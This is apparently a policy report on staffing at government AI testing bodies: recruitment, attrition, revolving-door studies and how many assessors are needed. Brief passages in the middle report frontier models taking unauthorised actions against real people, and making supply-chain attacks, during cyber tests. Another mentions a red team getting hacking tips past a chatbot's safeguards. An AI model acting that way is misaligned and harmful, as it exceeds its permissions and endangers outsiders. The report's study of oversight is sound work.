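Politicians often blame low pay for governments' difficulty in hiring AI experts. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. Michael McNamara, an MEP who worked on the AI Act, said that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other field but "don't compete" in AI.

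People who recruit technologists or follow recruitment closely often put more weight on speed and working conditions. Jennifer Anastasoff's two-month test for agencies is one example. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the institute could act like a startup within government. Its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

Comparing AISI with CAISI partly supports the recruiters. Both advertise a top salary worth about £145,000, but AISI has more than three times as many staff, so pay cannot explain the difference. CAISI's smaller budget explains much of it. CAISI's research scientists must also be US citizens, which excludes over half of new AI PhDs from American universities, whatever the salary. The Institute for Law & AI adds that security clearance rules on past drug use disqualify or discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley.

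AISI's total size also affects the estimate of CAISI's size. Transformer put AISI's staff at around 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. CAISI could therefore have up to about 80 people rather than 50. That would raise the upper estimate of technical assessors at the three testing bodies from 185 to about 210.

The AI Office is a less clear test, because it pays less than AISI, hires more slowly, chooses from fewer nationalities and is in a less popular city. Dozens of people applied for its adviser's post, so the salary did not put everyone off, but pay may still have mattered, since the best candidates may never have applied or may have wanted more than the grade allowed. AISI evidently thinks pay matters, because it spends so much on technical allowances.

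Pay is probably the main factor in whether a senior researcher at a developer considers government at all. Among people who have already applied, delays and eligibility rules may turn away more than pay does. Giving 100 technical staff at AISI another £50,000 each would cost £5 million, less than 8% of its £66 million budget. The best-paid would then earn £195,000, still less than half of the £400,000 assumed above. The raise might win over someone choosing between AISI and a university, but few people with an offer from Anthropic. Faster hiring would cost less and help recruit both groups.

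## How do governments lose the AI experts they have?

Governments lose AI experts who take other jobs, reach the end of a fixed term, or are dismissed or forced out for political reasons. A testing body can shrink this way even while it hires steadily. For example, a team of 100 assessors that hired 20 people a year could fall to fewer than 60. Other experts keep their jobs but fall behind the technology.

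### Leaving for other jobs

Better pay attracts experts to other governments as well as to companies. Transformer found LinkedIn posts showing that at least two members of the European AI Office moved in 2025 to AISI, which pays more. Friederike Grosse-Holz went the other way, from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit. These moves take an assessor from one government without reducing the total number of independent assessors. That number falls when an assessor joins a developer, because they can no longer judge that company independently.

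Some experts leave for reasons that have little to do with pay. A higher salary probably would not have kept Geoffrey Irving, for example, as AISI's chief scientist. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it had been his favourite job to date. He was leaving after about two years because his family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a nonprofit research group.

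AISI does not appear to publish the share of its staff who leave each year. According to Parallel Parliament, its parent department told Parliament that about 100 people joined the department and about 30 left in 2023–24, counting only those on its payroll. The department had about 1,500 civil servants in June 2023, so 30 departures would be 2%, which is implausibly low for a full year. The figure may cover only part of the year. Another parliamentary answer gives 148 departures since the department's records began. Neither answer separates AISI from the rest of the department.

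### When fixed terms end

Fixed terms cause predictable departures. For example, more than 400 engineers joined the US Tech Force between June and November 2026, most of them for two years. Unless agencies extend those terms, most of the group will leave between June and November 2028. Few of them are assessors, but a testing body that recruited the same way would have the same problem.

Short terms also limit the size of a team. An agency that hires 20 people a year for two years each can never have more than 40 of them at once. Four-year terms would double that to 80. An agency can recruit a replacement before a term ends, so that the two people overlap, but it can't do this for an unexpected resignation.

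### CAISI's directors

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after four days. According to a Washington Post account cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the White House demanded his resignation after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

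Burns's experience at a frontier developer was one of the best reasons to appoint him, but he lost the job because of it. Other people who have worked at Anthropic now have reason to doubt that CAISI would keep them for long.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to an official, everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim. This explanation is plausible because Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had reportedly spent the previous few weeks considering candidates for the permanent post. Raman then became acting director of CAISI. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent head.

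Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing models despite these changes and that Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety. The AP mentioned other departures but did not say how many. The plan to move three senior officials to the White House would keep their expertise in government, but CAISI would lose assessors if those officials stopped working on its tests. They may only have changed whom they report to, since the AP later described the new arrangement as informal.

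### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 federal technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent institute, also dismissed dozens of recent hires early that year, though it is unclear how many worked on AI. Most of the people who lost their jobs across the government did not assess frontier developers, so these cuts show how governments lose technical staff, but the totals don't measure how many assessors left.

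The best-documented losses are at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Between January and May 2025, one research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of all its staff, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of them had designed, built or overseen the agency's own AI projects, such as tools for finding tax fraud. The IRS also lost half of a separate AI team under its chief technology officer. The officer then paused or suspended support for 10 of that team's 11 projects.

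Some of those dismissed had substantial AI education and experience but were still on probation, the trial period for new federal employees. Agencies can dismiss probationary staff more easily than others, so an agency that has only recently begun to hire AI experts will lose a disproportionate share of them when it cuts new staff. The IRS later rehired some of these people but moved many of them to work unrelated to AI because other staff had left. Others who had been dismissed had already found new jobs.

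The losses at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, matter more for frontier AI. Horizon reported in about June 2026 that CISA had lost around a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. A 2026 executive order made CISA jointly responsible for developing a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. Some of those who left might have been able to help, though most CISA staff do other work. Horizon also reported that AI specialists had recently left the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has only a few dozen staff.

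The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which described a GAO report. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The division helps teach military staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines, so it does not assess developers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that the Pentagon authorised the ten posts only in 2023, so some of the seven empty posts may never have been filled.

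Nobody can say how many AI experts the Pentagon as a whole has lost. It lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 and did not consistently analyse the effects, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026). It also has no complete definition of its AI workforce. GAO had already recommended that the Pentagon set a timetable for producing one. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

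### Experts who fall behind

Officials who stay in government can gradually lose the ability to do their jobs as AI changes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only a model's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An AI agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process, so evaluators now have to examine every step. Someone who learned to score chatbots' answers in 2023 would need to learn how to do this.

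AISI had to change its procedures in 2026 after models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI described the incident as evidence of "a shift in the risk landscape". An engineer who last built a test environment in 2024 would probably have worried mainly about what a criminal could do with the model, and much less about the model attacking outsiders during the test.

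Experience with earlier models can also mislead assessors. In September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. An assessor relying on experience with the earlier models would have underestimated the risk.

Other knowledge lasts much longer. A biologist's understanding of how pathogens spread will still be useful in twenty years, as will a statistician's caution about small samples. Technical knowledge probably goes out of date fastest in people who stop running tests, for example because they have become managers. Regular work with new models slows this. If developers stopped giving a testing body early access, all its technical staff would begin to fall behind at once.

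### How quickly would a team shrink?

The combined effect of these losses is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a testing body starts with 100 assessors, somewhat fewer than the central estimate of 115 for AISI, CAISI and the AI Office's safety unit. Each year, 25% leave, 10% stay but fall out of date, and the body hires 20 new assessors. The number for the following year is then:

next year's assessors = this year's assessors × (1 − 0.25 − 0.10) + 20

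The team has 85 assessors after one year and about 75 after two. The decline then slows because a smaller team loses fewer people. The team levels off at about 57 assessors (20 ÷ 0.35), when annual losses equal the 20 new hires.

The body's headcount would hide much of this decline, because staff whose knowledge goes out of date remain on the payroll until they leave. If they also leave at 25% a year, total staff settles at 80, of whom 23 can no longer do the job. Headcount falls by 20%, while the number of assessors falls by 43%.

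None of these rates was measured. A 25% annual departure rate means people stay four years on average, longer than most fellowships but shorter than a traditional civil service career. The US nuclear regulator lost about 14% of its staff in 2025, and CISA lost about a third in its year of cuts. The 10% rate at which experts' knowledge falls out of date is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI assessors.

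| Change | Hired each year | Leave each year | Fall out of date each year | Assessors in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 25% | 10% | 57 |
| Halve the rate of falling out of date | 20 | 25% | 5% | 67 |
| Hire half as many again | 30 | 25% | 10% | 86 |
| Halve departures | 20 | 12.5% | 10% | 89 |
| Double hiring | 40 | 25% | 10% | 114 |

Doubling recruitment helps most, but the body would have to find 20 more qualified people every year. It would need 35 recruits a year just to stay at 100. Halving departures would leave the body with 89 assessors, as many as hiring 11 more people a year would, and it would also keep experienced staff. For a body that already struggles to recruit, reducing departures is probably the better place to start.

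A general pay rise would be an expensive way to retain experts, because most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Even if an extra £50,000 each halved the departure rate, each departure prevented would cost £400,000, nearly three times AISI's top salary. Renewing good people's fixed terms and not dismissing them for political reasons would both cost much less.

Hiring freezes leave agencies short of experts for years after they end. A body with a steady 57 assessors would drop to 37 after one year without recruitment, and three years after hiring resumed it would still have about 52. The IRS was under an indefinite freeze when GAO published its report in March 2026.

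### What leaves with them

When an official leaves, the government loses their contacts. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fall took part in talks with the company about restoring that access. He resigned the following month. His successor could read the notes of those meetings but would still have to learn whom to call at Anthropic and whose answers to trust. CAISI especially needs such contacts because developers work with it voluntarily.

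Knowledge of past work is also hard to replace if nobody wrote it down. The IRS office that handles contracts lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. Researchers elsewhere in the agency told GAO that they then had trouble answering officials' questions about existing contracts because the people who best understood the technical details had left. IRS officials also warned that the remaining staff might struggle to tell whether some AI projects were active, paused or cancelled.

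When experts leave a testing body, their successors may not know which prompts failed, which software fault spoiled an experiment, or why the team distrusted a high score. Published results seldom record all of this, so new staff could waste weeks repeating a test their predecessors had found useless, or trust an unreliable old score.

A new analyst can learn what a developer has promised in public by reading its old safety policies, but promises made in a meeting remain only in someone's notes or memory. CAISI's staff may have to rely more on notes and memory now that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments.

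If 25% of staff leave each year, an official has only a 24% chance of still being there after five years. If two officials heard a developer's promise, and their departures are independent, there is a 58% chance that both will have left by then. A dated note in a shared file would take a few minutes to write and would prevent most of this loss of knowledge. It would help less with questions nobody thought to ask at the time, such as whether the developer hesitated before agreeing.

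### Can turnover be good for a testing body?

Departures make room for people with newer skills. The AI Office gained up-to-date knowledge when it hired Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Arun Gupta, who runs the nonprofit NobleReach, argues that early-career staff bring new approaches to AI. He wants public service to be part of a career that may also include industry, according to MeriTalk.

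A variation on the earlier example supports him. Suppose a body has 100 posts and immediately fills every vacancy with someone whose knowledge is current. If 25% of staff leave and 10% fall out of date each year, about 71 of the 100 will be up to date in the long run. If only 10% leave, the number falls to 50, because people who have fallen behind stay longer. Higher turnover therefore improves the team's technical knowledge, but it also cuts the average stay from ten years to four. Regular retraining would keep more people current while the body kept their memory of past work.

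The benefit disappears if the body cannot fill its vacancies. When GAO reported, the IRS had its own hiring freeze, and even without it could hire no more than one person for every four who left. Under that rule, a testing body that lost 25 people could replace only six. Vacancies also do more harm in small teams. CAISI may have only two or three people who can assess any one subject, so a six-month vacancy could leave nobody to check the work of the person who remains.

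Newcomers also need time to become useful. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the conference where Gupta spoke that technical knowledge must be combined with an understanding of the government programme it serves. She recommended early orientation for fellows on short assignments.

Turnover is therefore most useful among the engineers who design and run tests, provided they overlap with their replacements. It does the most harm in senior posts that take a year or more to fill, and among people who track developers' conduct. A testing body could reasonably hire many of its engineers for three or four years while giving permanent jobs to its senior scientists and the people who track what developers have promised.

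## Does hiring from AI developers help or bias assessment?

Engineers who leave a testing body after three or four years may well look for work at the developers they assessed, and some of them came from those companies. Economists call this movement between a regulator and the firms it oversees the revolving door. Studies of other regulators have found more evidence that officials favour prospective employers than former ones, but researchers have studied officials who came from industry much less.

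Someone who has trained models at an AI developer can help assess one because they can guess which internal measurements exist, which model snapshot probably produced a score, and which tests the company ran but left out of its system card. But they may also trust old colleagues too readily or share the company's ideas about what counts as normal.

The hope of a future job could make officials stricter or more lenient. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) sets out two hypotheses. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, firms hire former officials for their expertise, so officials who want such a job work harder and enforce the rules more strictly to show their skill. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, firms hire them for their influence or as a reward for favours, so officials who want such a job go easy on firms. A developer that wanted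 better safeguards might hire an assessor who had broken its old ones, while a developer that mainly wanted to avoid conflict with the government would prefer an assessor who had never embarrassed it.

### Lawyers at the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets. deHaan and his co-authors traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers, who had worked on 284 civil cases against companies accused of misstating their accounts between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms and 11% for other employers.

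The researchers judged a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages, in cases that involved damages, but did no better or worse on the other two measures.

The pattern was stronger among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely, according to a manuscript of *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014).

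These results fit the human capital hypothesis, but they don't prove that the prospect of a job made anyone work harder. The most talented lawyers may both win more and get the best offers. The researchers adjusted for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, but these are imperfect measures of talent. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

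The study's biggest gap is that it examines only what happens after the SEC decides to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped an investigation before then, and the SEC does not publish data on those decisions. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. He said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

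The manuscript also looked at lawyers who had worked for private law firms before joining the SEC. Across 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between their results and those of other lawyers. This is the closest available evidence on hiring from AI developers, but the comparison is loose because the lawyers came from firms that represent companies, not from the companies themselves. Two older studies cited in the manuscript found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in industry were more sympathetic to it. A later critic pointed out that the commissioners' politics could explain this just as well.

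### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found clear favouritism at the US Patent and Trademark Office. The study linked just over one million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one, the law firm that filed it, and the examiner's later employer. Examiners who left to practise patent law had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

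This study gives much stronger evidence of causation than the SEC study. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random to examiners within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick the easy applications from their favourite firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how each examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated each firm, so generous examiners and unusually good firms cannot explain the result.

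The favouritism was greater when private employers were adding more jobs. In years of weak job growth, examiners' grant rate for their future employers was 7.4 percentage points higher than for other firms, compared with 16 points higher in years of strong growth. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, which suggests that they were trying to please several possible employers.

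The last test used the location of examiners' universities, because people tend to take jobs near where they studied. Examiners who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office had not. The examiners chose their universities before they saw any applications, so the applications cannot have caused this preference. The most natural explanation is that the examiners who left had hoped for jobs near where they studied.

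The favoured patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Overall, though, patents granted by departing examiners received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, so these examiners may have been better than average at their jobs except when a possible employer was involved. The working paper had not been peer reviewed as of its 2024 revision. It cautions that its results do not, on their own, justify restricting where officials can work after they leave.

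### Drug reviewers

The most widely reported figures on drug regulation come from Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors who looked up the later careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that 15 of them (27%) went on to work or consult for the drug industry. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* gives the share among the 26 who left as 57%.

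The published accounts give 27 reviewers who stayed and 26 who left, which makes 53, not 55. Bien and Prasad could not establish where eight of the 55 worked, so the number who joined industry may be higher. Even a perfect count would not show bias, because they recorded where reviewers went, not how they had judged drugs. According to The Scientist's *Q&A*, they found no impropriety.

*The FDA Revolving Door*, a doctoral thesis by Yang (2023), compared reviewers' work by linking 724 reviewers to 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers left for companies that had submitted applications in that period. Supervisors who later joined these companies had approved drugs that had more reports of harm once on sale, which suggests less rigorous reviews. Junior reviewers who later left had spent longer on their reviews than colleagues who stayed.

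Yang argues that rank explains the difference, because junior reviewers have little power to do a company a favour but have time to show diligence, while senior reviewers have the power but less time. This is plausible, but reports of harm are a rough measure of how well the FDA reviewed a drug, since they also depend on how many people take it and how ill they are.

### Why do the results differ?

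The effect of people moving between government and industry depends partly on the agency, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues by comparing studies of several agencies. Patent examiners decide mostly alone, and busy supervisors approve their decisions with little checking, so hardly anyone would notice one generous grant. SEC trial lawyers usually share a case with colleagues, and opposing law firms can see how good they are.

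The studies also cover different stages of the work. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied a rule that restricts what senior federal employees can do in the year after they leave. The rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In the records of 22 million employees, they found 33 agencies where suspiciously many people earned just under the threshold. They concluded that these employees were holding down their own pay to avoid the restrictions.

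The SEC was exempt from this rule until 2013. Once it applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold had worse job prospects outside the agency, and they stepped up their enforcement. This suggests that the hope of a good outside job had made them lenient, which seems to contradict deHaan's result. Both findings could be true if lawyers pursued fewer cases than they should have but fought hard in those they did bring. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

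AI assessment resembles SEC litigation in some ways and patent examination in others. Assessors often work in teams, and developers have good reason to hire them for their technical skill. But the companies that might hire assessors are the ones they assess, there are only a few such companies, and governments publish little of the assessors' work.

Assessors could most easily be lenient in decisions that outsiders never see, such as which tests to run, how strongly to word a finding, or when to stop attacking a safeguard. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the team had stopped after five hours, it could have truthfully reported that the safeguards held.

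### Who has moved between governments and developers?

Leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) have come from both inside and outside the industry. In June 2026, AISI reported that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI's Paul Christiano had previously worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns was a researcher at Anthropic before he briefly led CAISI.

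These hires were partly a matter of policy. In the European AI Office's first months, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that the British and American institutes had made recruiting people with experience at frontier companies a key performance indicator. That made sense for new institutes with almost no expertise. But an institute that tracks only this experience may not notice if half its team comes from one developer.

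People also move from government to AI developers. Dean Ball was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. He then worked at a think tank, and in 2026 he announced that he would join OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he could not think clearly about frontier developers as a new centre of power without working at one. His team is separate from OpenAI's lobbyists, and he kept the right to publish his own views.

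Ball's move is weak evidence about assessors because he wrote policy and did not test models, but it shows what a developer can gain by hiring a former official. He knows how the White House drafts AI policy and who takes part, and OpenAI could benefit from that knowledge even if he never contacts a former colleague on its behalf. He went because he thought outsiders were missing too much, which also supports the case for hiring from developers.

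Individual cases like these cannot show how often people move or whether their judgements change when they do. AISI describes its technical staff as coming from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, but does not say how many came from each. Bien and Prasad traced their 55 reviewers using LinkedIn, company websites and public personnel records. One researcher could probably do the same for AISI's 100 or so technical staff in a few weeks. To test for bias, the researcher would also need to know which developers each person assessed and what they concluded.

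### Does foundation money narrow the range of views?

A few foundations pay for many of the institutes and fellowships that train AI policy experts, so critics also argue that governments may hear a narrow range of views. If one foundation supports a minister's adviser, the institute that trained her and the researchers she cites, the minister could easily mistake their agreement for three independent opinions.

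This bias would differ from a developer's. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes has no interest in seeing an assessor pass a dangerous model, but it might favour recruits who share its worries. A team chosen that way could spend too much time on loss of control and too little on fraud or competition between companies.

The fellowships have a reasonable defence. Horizon's fellows answer to their host offices, some of which would otherwise have no AI expert. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to apply, so similar views among fellows are not evidence that funders buy opinions. But selection alone can still produce a narrow group that agrees too much. The simplest remedy is for an office to recruit through several routes and ask applicants who paid for their earlier work.

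Foundation money also reaches journalists who cover the subject. Transformer, which has reported on CAISI's staffing and the AI Office's empty posts, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports GovAI. The disclosure appears in an article that argued for giving CAISI more money and authority and mentioned an idea from Coefficient Giving's head of public policy. These ties are a reason to want a second source for Transformer's judgements, such as its description of CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, though they don't make its staff figures wrong.

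### What do the safeguards cost?

A ban on hiring from developers would exclude the best-informed candidates, and the SEC study did not find the bias that a ban would be meant to prevent. Governments have less restrictive safeguards, but all of them are harder to use in a small team.

Recusal means officials stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. POGO's *SEC Recusals Highlight Revolving Door Dangers* describes a settlement with JPMorgan Chase in which two of the SEC's five commissioners could not vote because they had done legal work for the bank. The other three approved it two to one, so two of the five commissioners decided the outcome.

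If former employees of a developer must recuse themselves from assessing it, an AI institute could run out of assessors. If three people at CAISI can assess a given subject, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of having worked for the developer, there is a 26% chance that recusal would leave one assessor or none. At AISI, with about a dozen people per subject, this would almost never happen. A small institute could let former employees suggest where to look while others run the tests and sign the conclusions. It could also ask another country's institute to take over the assessment.

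Waiting periods limit what officials can do after they leave government. Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that American law permanently bars former officials from representing a private party on a specific matter they handled in government. A two-year ban covers a broader range of matters. These rules leave a large gap because they restrict contact with the government, not employment. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* reported that the SEC's former head of enforcement could not appear before the agency for a year but could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. The FDA has told departing staff that they too can work behind the scenes, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024).

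The gap matters more in AI, because a developer may want a former assessor for their knowledge rather than their contacts. Someone who has tested three companies' unreleased models and then joins one of them knows a good deal about its two rivals and about how the government looks for faults. Europe's medicines regulator has a stricter rule that would fit this case better. Mezher reports that its former staff must declare new jobs for two years, and that its director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there.

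A full ban on working for developers would be expensive for the people it covered. If ten assessors left each year and AISI kept paying each of them its top salary of £145,000 for another year, it would spend £1.45 million a year, about 2% of its budget. But an assessor with a £400,000 job waiting would still lose £255,000 and would return to the field with knowledge a year out of date. This would probably deter many good candidates from applying.

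Longer waiting periods may not achieve much. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their results to build a model of the federal workforce and compare policies. In the model, extending the restriction on senior staff from one year to two reduced leniency by only 0.5%, partly because employees could keep their salaries below the threshold that triggers the restriction. Doubling the chance that a lenient official is caught and reprimanded halved leniency, but it also reduced the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1%.

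Testing bodies can catch leniency by mixing their teams and publishing their methods. They could pair each former employee of a developer with someone who has never worked there, such as an academic or an intelligence officer. This would strain CAISI's resources, because it takes two people for work that one might have done. Yang's results suggest pairing senior staff first, because they have the most power to do favours.

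Publishing methods lets outsiders check whether assessors chose an easy test or stopped too soon. But developers could train their models to pass a published test, and criminals could copy a published attack. An institute could avoid most of these problems by announcing in advance how many hours it will spend attacking a safeguard and what would count as a failure, while keeping the prompts secret. Before CAISI could do this, it would need permission to resume publishing.

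The cheapest check may be to have a second team repeat a few randomly chosen tests without seeing the first team's results. At a loss rate of 4.1%, a body that hires 20 people a year would lose fewer than one of them. The true loss could be larger, because AI experts have better offers elsewhere than most federal employees.

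## Would more experts in government be enough?

Governments need more assessors, but hiring them would solve only part of the problem. A testing body would need about 30 assessors just to spend four weeks on each major new model. CAISI and the European AI Office's safety unit probably have fewer than that, because not all of their staff could judge a developer's technical claims. CAISI's tests also seem to have had little effect when American officials restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026. Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a company from releasing a model. The AI Office can order a model off the EU market, but it has few people to check what developers tell it.

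### How many people do the proposals ask for?

The usual European target is 160 staff by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* attributes this figure to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech summary, attributes it to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts.

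Pour Demain's target of 160 people covers everyone who supervises general-purpose models, so it may be less ambitious than it looks. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 38 people in its safety unit and 34 in its regulation and compliance unit. The target is about four times the size of the safety unit, but only a little more than twice the size of the two units combined.

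Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, argued in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that those two units should grow faster, to more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. The Commission had promised 200 people by then for the team enforcing its law on online platforms, and he wanted it to match that for AI. He also noted that Britain's institute had over 150 staff and no law to enforce, while only about 30 people at the AI Office were implementing the AI Act. Voss compared the units with other teams but did not estimate how much work they would have. By July 2026, the two units had 72 people, just over a third of what he had asked for.

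The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. These are probably the "additional 38 people" whom Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described as about to begin work. This explanation fits better than assuming Associated Press meant the existing safety unit, which also had 38 people.

Growth after 2027 will be harder. Lidovky.cz's *Evropská komise by si měla utáhnout opasek* reports that nine governments, including Germany's, want the Commission to drop a plan for about 2,500 extra staff between 2028 and 2034. The plan would cost an estimated €1.4 billion, or about €80,000 per post per year. At that price, raising the safety unit from 38 people to 160 would cost just under €10 million a year and use about 5% of the new posts. The nine governments object to the Commission's overall growth, but the AI Office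 would have to compete with every other department for any new posts that were still approved.

The US House bill on CAISI would authorise $20 million a year because that is the House Appropriations Committee's current ceiling for such a bill, according to Transformer. An earlier draft of a broader AI law included $100 million. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, offered an amendment to raise its figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Even City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argued that CAISI needed more capacity.

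If CAISI spent as much per technical employee as AISI does, $20 million would support about 23 technical staff and $100 million about 114.

### How much work is there?

None of these figures shows how many people the testing itself would occupy. Suppose developers release 15 major models a year, and five people spend four weeks testing each model in each of four risk domains:

15 releases × 4 domains × 5 people × 4 weeks = 1,200 weeks of work

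1,200 ÷ 40 working weeks a year = 30 people

The four domains could be those the European Commission has singled out: chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The US government can also expect roughly four weeks. Leicht says in *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, that a 2026 executive order gives officials four weeks with a new model.

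Fifteen releases a year would mean three from each of five developers, which may be too few. Anthropic had released at least five models or pairs of models by the end of September 2026. If all five developers matched that, there would be 25 releases a year, and testing them would take 50 people.

A team of 30 would also be unable to test two releases at once, because each test occupies 20 people for four weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so tests of both would have overlapped for a week and required 40 people during that week.

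Besides testing new releases, assessors must investigate incidents at short notice and design new evaluations, because existing ones stop being useful as models improve. If they spent half their time testing new releases, 15 releases would require 60 assessors. That excludes lawyers, managers and anyone who records what developers have promised, so a target of 160 for the EU looks reasonable.

AISI probably has enough assessors for this workload, but CAISI and the AI Office probably don't. Even with an annual budget of $20 million, CAISI would have slightly fewer than 30 technical staff if it spent at AISI's rate.

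Governments could divide the work, since AISI and CAISI have already agreed to share research and model testing. Each domain accounts for only 7.5 of the 30 people, so AISI could, for example, cover cyberattacks while CAISI covered biology. Each would still need someone who could tell whether the other's results were sound, and the biological results might be too sensitive to share in full.

A small team could also test less. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a July 2026 letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against devoting all resources to cyberattack and loss of control because they were in the headlines, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Both are partly right, since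 the AI Office could test fewer developers without ignoring whole categories of risk. Touzet also did not want it to neglect biology.

### CAISI and the restrictions on Anthropic

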